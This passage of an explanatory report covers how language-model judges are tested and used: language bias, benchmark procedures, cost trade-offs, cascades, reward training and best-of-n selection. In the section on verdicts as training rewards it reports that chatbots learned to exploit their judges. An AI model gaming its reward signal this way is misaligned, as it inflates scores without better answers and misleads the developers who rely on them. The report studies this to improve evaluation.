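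Wang and colleagues trained SFR-Judge-8B on another 12,500 pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers, which raised its benchmark score from 39.3% to 55.6%, just above o1's. The same training took the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B only to 45.2%, so SFR-Judge-8B's earlier broad training was a useful foundation. However, the new pairs came from RAGTruth, a dataset that also supplied some of the benchmark's pairs, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the material.

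### Answers in other languages

Almost all of these tests are in English. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (January 2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested seven judges in 15 languages. The judges included Prometheus 2 and M-Prometheus, which was fine-tuned for several languages. They used 11,478 professionally translated multiple-choice questions and asked each judge to choose between the right option and a wrong one.

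When both options were in the same language, the judges did best in European languages, less well in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where some scored close to chance. The gaps between languages were smaller in maths and engineering than in psychology or business. Lower accuracy in a language may simply mean that the model is less proficient in it.

Mixed pairs are a more direct test of bias. Zhou and colleagues measured the preference for English as the accuracy when the right option is in English minus the accuracy when it is in the other language. A judge with accuracies of 80% and 60% would thus have a preference of 20 points. With English questions, most judges preferred English options, although the prompt told them to ignore language. With questions in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse almost always preferred English, while M-Prometheus almost always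 preferred the language of the question.

One possible explanation is that judges favour text they find easy to predict. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text's tokens high probabilities. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between differences in perplexity and M-Prometheus's preferences, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation. Language still affected the preferences when perplexity was equal, especially for Yoruba. The judges had to answer with a single digit, so these results may not apply to judges that reason first. They also may not apply to long chatbot answers.

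### A test procedure for a new judge

The following steps would catch most of the failures described here.

1. Collect a few hundred pairs from the intended use, with questions that do not occur in the training data and some answers from models newer than the judge. The margin of error is roughly 2√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of pairs. At 80% accuracy, 400 pairs give a margin of 4 points and 1,600 give 2.

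2. Have at least two people label every pair independently, and compute their agreement with each other. This is the human figure to compare the judge with, since it comes from the same pairs.

3. If a model has to supply the labels, use one unrelated to the judge's teacher, and ask it for a verdict in both orders. Liu and colleagues dropped every pair on which their labelling model, GPT-4o, changed its mind. This removed 58% of the cases from one question set and 51% from the other. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the test is also easier, so a human-labelled sample of the dropped pairs is worth keeping.

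4. Run some rivals with the same code: the untrained base model, a good general model with a prompt, and a small classifier trained on the judge's data. Add a program that always picks the longer answer. If the classifier does as well as the judge on unfamiliar pairs, the judge's ability to write is adding little to its verdicts.

5. Show every pair in both orders. Report position-consistent accuracy, the F1 for each verdict and the share of unreadable outputs, as well as plain agreement.

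6. Add pairs designed to mislead the judge, such as a polished answer to the wrong question, an invented summary of a missing article or a padded copy of a good answer. If users write in several languages, include mixed pairs with the right answer in each.

7. Give the judge the same pairs with opposite instructions, for instance to prefer the more complete answer and then the more concise one. On pairs where the two criteria favour different answers, a judge that reads its instructions should change its verdict.

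8. Choose public benchmarks by what they test: JudgeBench for correctness, ContextualJudgeBench for answers based on documents. Set a minimum score for each kind of case before running the tests, because a good average can hide a result like SFR-Judge's 32.4%. Repeat the tests on fresh pairs whenever the models under comparison change.

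## Putting the judge to use

A developer who needs a judge can fine-tune a small model or write a prompt for a strong general one. The better choice depends on how many judgments they need, whether they can send the data to an outside company, how stable the task is and how often the criteria will change.

### Tuning a judge or prompting a general model

The best general models are now much more accurate than fine-tuned judges on hard questions with a correct answer. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran current models on JudgeBench's 350 pairs and averaged their accuracy over both answer orders. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94.7% when it reasoned first. GPT-5.6 reached 93.1% with reasoning and 84.4% without. The nearest comparable figure for a recent fine-tuned judge is JudgePanel's 74.5%, measured in a single order on a larger set of JudgeBench pairs.

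A more elaborate prompt can also partly substitute for training. In *RTLC*, Morandi (2026) tested a three-step procedure on JudgeBench in May 2026 with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Following the prompt, the model explains the topic as if to a beginner, looks for gaps in its explanation and simplifies it before deciding. It does this ten times with some randomness, then reviews its ten judgments and gives a final verdict.

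| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 64.6% |
| One judgment with the teaching prompt | 74.0% |
| Majority vote of ten such judgments | 77.7% |
| Model reviews its ten judgments | 78.6% |

Much of the first gain may come from letting the model reason, because the verdict-only prompt left it about 5 tokens of output and the teaching prompt about 480. In a pilot on 50 pairs, the teaching prompt beat plain step-by-step reasoning and other alternatives by 3 to 7 points, which is only two to four pairs. The value of the final review is also uncertain. Morandi reports that the review and the majority vote disagreed on 24 pairs and the review was right on 18. That would be a net gain of 12 pairs, but the accuracy figures differ by only about three pairs.

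According to Morandi, the full procedure costs 47 times as much as the verdict-only prompt. That roughly matches the increase in total tokens, but the true ratio may be higher, because output grows from 5 tokens to more than 5,000 and providers usually charge more for output. A newer model may be better value, since GPT-5.6 scored higher with the verdict-only prompt than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the full procedure.

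Fine-tuning still improves small models if there are enough labels. *JudgeProfile* compared fine-tuning with prompting on 11,765 test pairs from 17 datasets. The prompted judge received six criteria suited to each dataset.

| Base model | Unchanged | Six criteria in the prompt | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per dataset | Fine-tuned, all 35,156 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
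| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 64.8% | 68.5% |

When fine-tuned on all the training data, the 4-billion-parameter model overtook the unchanged 27-billion-parameter one. With 256 labels per dataset, fine-tuning did worse than the six criteria on every model. Both methods had an advantage they might lack in practice, because the test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs and the researchers used all the training labels to pick the six criteria.

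*FairJudge* also found that its small fine-tuned judge, which comes in versions with 2 to 8 billion parameters, clearly beat general models of similar size on PandaLM's human-labelled test. But fine-tuned judges tend to be weaker on unfamiliar material, and *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concludes that most specialised judges are too limited for general use.

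Prompting is safer if the criteria are likely to change, because a developer can edit a prompt in minutes, while a tuned judge may ignore new instructions. Adding criteria can also be cheap. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), task criteria and repeated sampling raised a prompted judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 72.3% to 85.8% at 1.3 times the cost.

Developers who want privacy no longer need to fine-tune a judge, because they can now download capable general models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested one of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with only a prompt. The model was no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at deciding whether a proof passes, and it cost $0.0016 per proof, compared with $0.162 for Opus. However, Opus's scores matched the human ranking of the proofs more closely.

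Very high volume is still an argument for tuning. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-6 at low reasoning effort cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgments. The $4,000 that Zhu and colleagues spent on labels for JudgeLM would buy about 330,000 judgments at that rate. A tuned judge therefore has to replace at least that many before it saves money, even without counting the cost of processors and staff time.

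Decision models move this point much further away. They take a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer without generating any text. One of them, TypeSafe's Jev, cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, so $4,000 would buy about 91 million. Li and colleagues found that Jev came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be read directly from the text. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, maths and logic puzzles.

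A reference answer can close much of that gap. In Subramanian's test, a newer version of Jev scored 82.3% on JudgeBench when it compared the two answers directly, and 91.4% when it checked whether each answer's conclusion agreed with a reference that GPT-5.6 had written for the question. Some decision models have open weights, and Li and colleagues report that the best of these now match Jev's accuracy, so one is worth trying before training a judge from scratch. Fine-tuning makes most sense for a narrow, stable task with thousands of reliable labels and a steady need for judgments, particularly if the data is private.

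### Comparing models and training settings

Wang and colleagues tested PandaLM on its intended job, choosing training settings. They fine-tuned each of the five base models that had supplied the answers for PandaLM's training data, using every combination of five training lengths, four learning rates, two optimisers (the rules for updating the weights) and two schedules for changing the learning rate. That makes 80 configurations per base model.

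Comparing each of the 80 configurations with every other would take 3,160 comparisons per base model. Instead, Wang and colleagues divided them into four blocks of 20, found the best in each block by sequential comparisons, and then compared the four winners. If each comparison eliminates one configuration, this takes 79 comparisons per base model. Running each comparison twice for five base models gives 790, close to the 800 they report.

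They then compared the chosen settings with the defaults from Alpaca, an early project that fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions. The test had 170 questions, and the figures are averages over the five base models.

| Judged by | Chosen settings win | Chosen settings lose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6 | 25.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 96.8 |
| People | 79.8 | 25.2 | 65.0 |

The chosen settings won more often than they lost for every base model, whether people or GPT-4 judged the answers. The improvement was larger in the human judgments, partly because GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie when it contradicted itself after the answers were swapped. A judge that matched people on only 59.3% of single pairs could therefore still pick better settings, because scattered errors largely cancel out over many questions. A consistent bias would not cancel out, and the search could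 select settings whose answers fit that bias.

The result is weaker evidence of how good PandaLM's choices were. Alpaca's defaults were one of the 80 configurations, and a simpler selection method might also have found a better one. If the search used the same 170 questions as the final test, the improvement is somewhat inflated.

For a comparison of different models, the number of calls is easy to work out in advance. Ten models form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. With 500 questions and both answer orders, the judge has to make 45 × 500 × 2 = 45,000 judgments. There are cheaper designs:

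| Design for ten models and 500 questions | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| Every pair of models, both orders | 45,000 |
| Nine models against the tenth, both orders | 9,000 |
| Each answer graded alone | 5,000 |

The full comparison would cost about $548 with GPT-6 and $2 with Jev at the fees Li and colleagues measured, though longer answers would cost more. JudgeLM-7B would take 27 minutes on eight A100 processors at its published speed, if it leaves out its explanations. Comparing every model with one fixed opponent cuts the number of calls by four fifths, but two models that both beat that opponent easily may be hard to tell apart. A compromise is to use the fixed opponent first, then directly compare only the models with the closest results.

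### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can use different judges for different pairs. In CascadedEval, Huang and colleagues use a fine-tuned judge for the pairs on which it is confident and GPT-4 for the rest.

They measure confidence by how strongly the judge's probability is concentrated on a few possible tokens at each step of its output. They average this concentration over the output and subtract the same measure for the base model, so that the result reflects what the judge learned in fine-tuning. (The published formula is an entropy, which is high when the judge is unsure, so its sign has to be reversed.)

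The subtraction seems to add little. On the more confident half of each of four test sets, it raised JudgeLM-7B's accuracy on two sets and lowered it on two. Selecting by confidence does work well, however. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM-7B was right on 79.8% of the more confident half, compared with 67.5% of a random half.

Huang and colleagues sent the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4:

| | JudgeLM-7B alone | CascadedEval | GPT-4 alone |
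|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four test sets | 69.68% | 77.51% | 78.92% |
| Average without JudgeLM's own test | 65.4% | 75.2% | 77.1% |

An older version of GPT-4 labelled JudgeLM's own test set, which could favour both judges there, but leaving that set out hardly changes the results. Much of the gain comes from using GPT-4 on half the cases. Sending GPT-4 a random half would give about 74.3% on the four sets, so choosing the cases with the confidence measure accounts for roughly 3 of the 7.8 points gained.

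More recent cascades use better judges in both roles. Li and colleagues used Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 as the second, and set the confidence threshold before the test. On 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, the cascade passed 31% to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

How much the cascade saves depends on the material. It sent 25% of the RewardBench pairs to GPT-6, but 65% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. On two other collections where the verdict depends on correctness, it sent 74% and matched GPT-6's accuracy, but saved only a quarter of the fee. Subramanian saw a similar contrast with Opus 5.5 as the stronger judge. On LLMBar, the cascade matched the 91.7% accuracy of Opus alone by sending it 17% of the pairs, but on JudgeBench it was still two points behind after sending 60%.

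A cascade is nearly pointless if its first judge is weak. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the first judge was so rarely confident that the cascade passed 92% to 100% of cases to the next judge. Even a good cascade may not improve accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cascades often cut the cost by more than half but did not reliably beat the best single judge.

The main danger is a judge that is confidently wrong. Li and colleagues measured how often a judge was less confident in a wrong verdict than in a correct one; a figure of 50% would make its confidence useless. For Jev, the figure was 84% when the two answers had similar styles but 76% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. On open-ended prose without a reference, every language-model judge they tested performed close to chance but was still confident.

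The threshold should therefore be chosen using labelled pairs like those the judge will see in use. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold with the highest estimated accuracy carried about a 45% risk of losing more than two points. Choosing it by a cautious lower bound on accuracy cut that risk to about 5%. *SCOPE* (2026) formally guarantees that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit, but only if the new pairs resemble the labelled ones.

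The stronger judge can also be the same model with its reasoning switched on. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning. Reasoning was most worth the extra computation in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers trained a router that decides for each pair whether the judge should reason, within a fixed budget.

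### Verdicts as training rewards

A judge's verdicts can also serve as rewards for a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. Small errors in the verdicts matter more here than in a comparison of finished models, because training keeps pushing the chatbot towards whatever the judge rewards.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, from March 2026, ran a controlled test of this. The same large model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled the judges' training data and later evaluated the chatbots trained with those judges. The table shows how often pairwise judges based on Qwen3-8B gave the same verdict as gpt-oss-120b.

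| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 90.0% | 94.8% |

The tuned judges were only 4.8 points apart, but they produced very different chatbots. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with each judge, rewarding each answer by the share of rival answers it beat. The chatbot trained with the non-reasoning judge steadily improved according to that judge but got worse according to gpt-oss-120b. The chatbot trained with the reasoning judge improved according to both its own judge and gpt-oss-120b. It also scored 90.8% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's much stronger o3. However, the chatbots learned to exploit their judges, so even the high scores are not evidence of good answers.

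Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict which judge would be better for training. Among the pointwise judges, a non-reasoning one with 14 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a reasoning one with 4 billion (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But only the chatbot trained with the smaller judge kept improving when gpt-oss-120b scored it. A developer should therefore track the chatbot's progress with a judge not used in training, and have people read samples of the chatbot's answers, since the separate judge can also be wrong.

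Pairwise rewards also take a lot of computation. A pointwise judge gives eight grades for eight answers to a question, but those answers form 28 pairs, and training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long. Even the pointwise experiments with a reasoning judge used 32 A100 processors to train the chatbot and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours.

The form of the grade matters if a developer chooses pointwise rewards to save time. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. The judges checked medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria for each question, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results.

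Suppose there are three equally important criteria and two answers each meet the same two. With true-or-false verdicts, both answers get a reward of 0.67, so the model can't learn from them which is better. If the judge rates one answer 9, 8 and 3 out of 10 and the other 7, 7 and 2, the rewards are 0.67 and 0.53. Ratings reduced the share of tied rewards in all eight training settings.

The chatbots trained with ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence by itself, since a fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. Ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, but in only three of eight with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Ratings did not make the judges consistently more accurate, and gpt-oss-20b was slightly less accurate with them in all four settings where the researchers measured this. Evidently, a somewhat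 less accurate judge can be more useful for training if it separates the answers instead of giving many of them the same reward.

In the same study, giving the verdict first and then explaining it produced the best average score in 12 of 16 settings, ahead of explaining first or not explaining at all. This seems to conflict with the March study's results for reasoning judges. But the judges in this comparison had no special training, and their explanations were short comments on one criterion, so the result may not apply to a judge that has learned to reason at length.

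### Picking the best of several answers

A judge can improve a chatbot's output without changing the chatbot by choosing the best of several answers. In the September study, choosing the best of 4 answers raised the average score by 7.8 points, and choosing the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. The judge and the final grader used the same criteria, so the measured gains are probably larger than the improvement users would notice.

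Choosing the best of several answers is a good use for a judge that takes little compute and is given a reference, because all the answers to a question can share one reference. Subramanian had judges choose among 16 answers to questions with one correct result and measured how often the chosen answer was right.

| Judge | Correct choice | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with a reference from GPT-5.6 | 90.8% | $0.0051 |
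| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 91.2% | $0.0827 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.6% | $0.1308 |

Jev came close to GPT-5.6 at about a sixteenth of the cost. A pairwise judge could pick one of the 16 answers by knockout in 15 comparisons, or 30 if it judges each pair in both orders, but an early mistake could eliminate the best answer.
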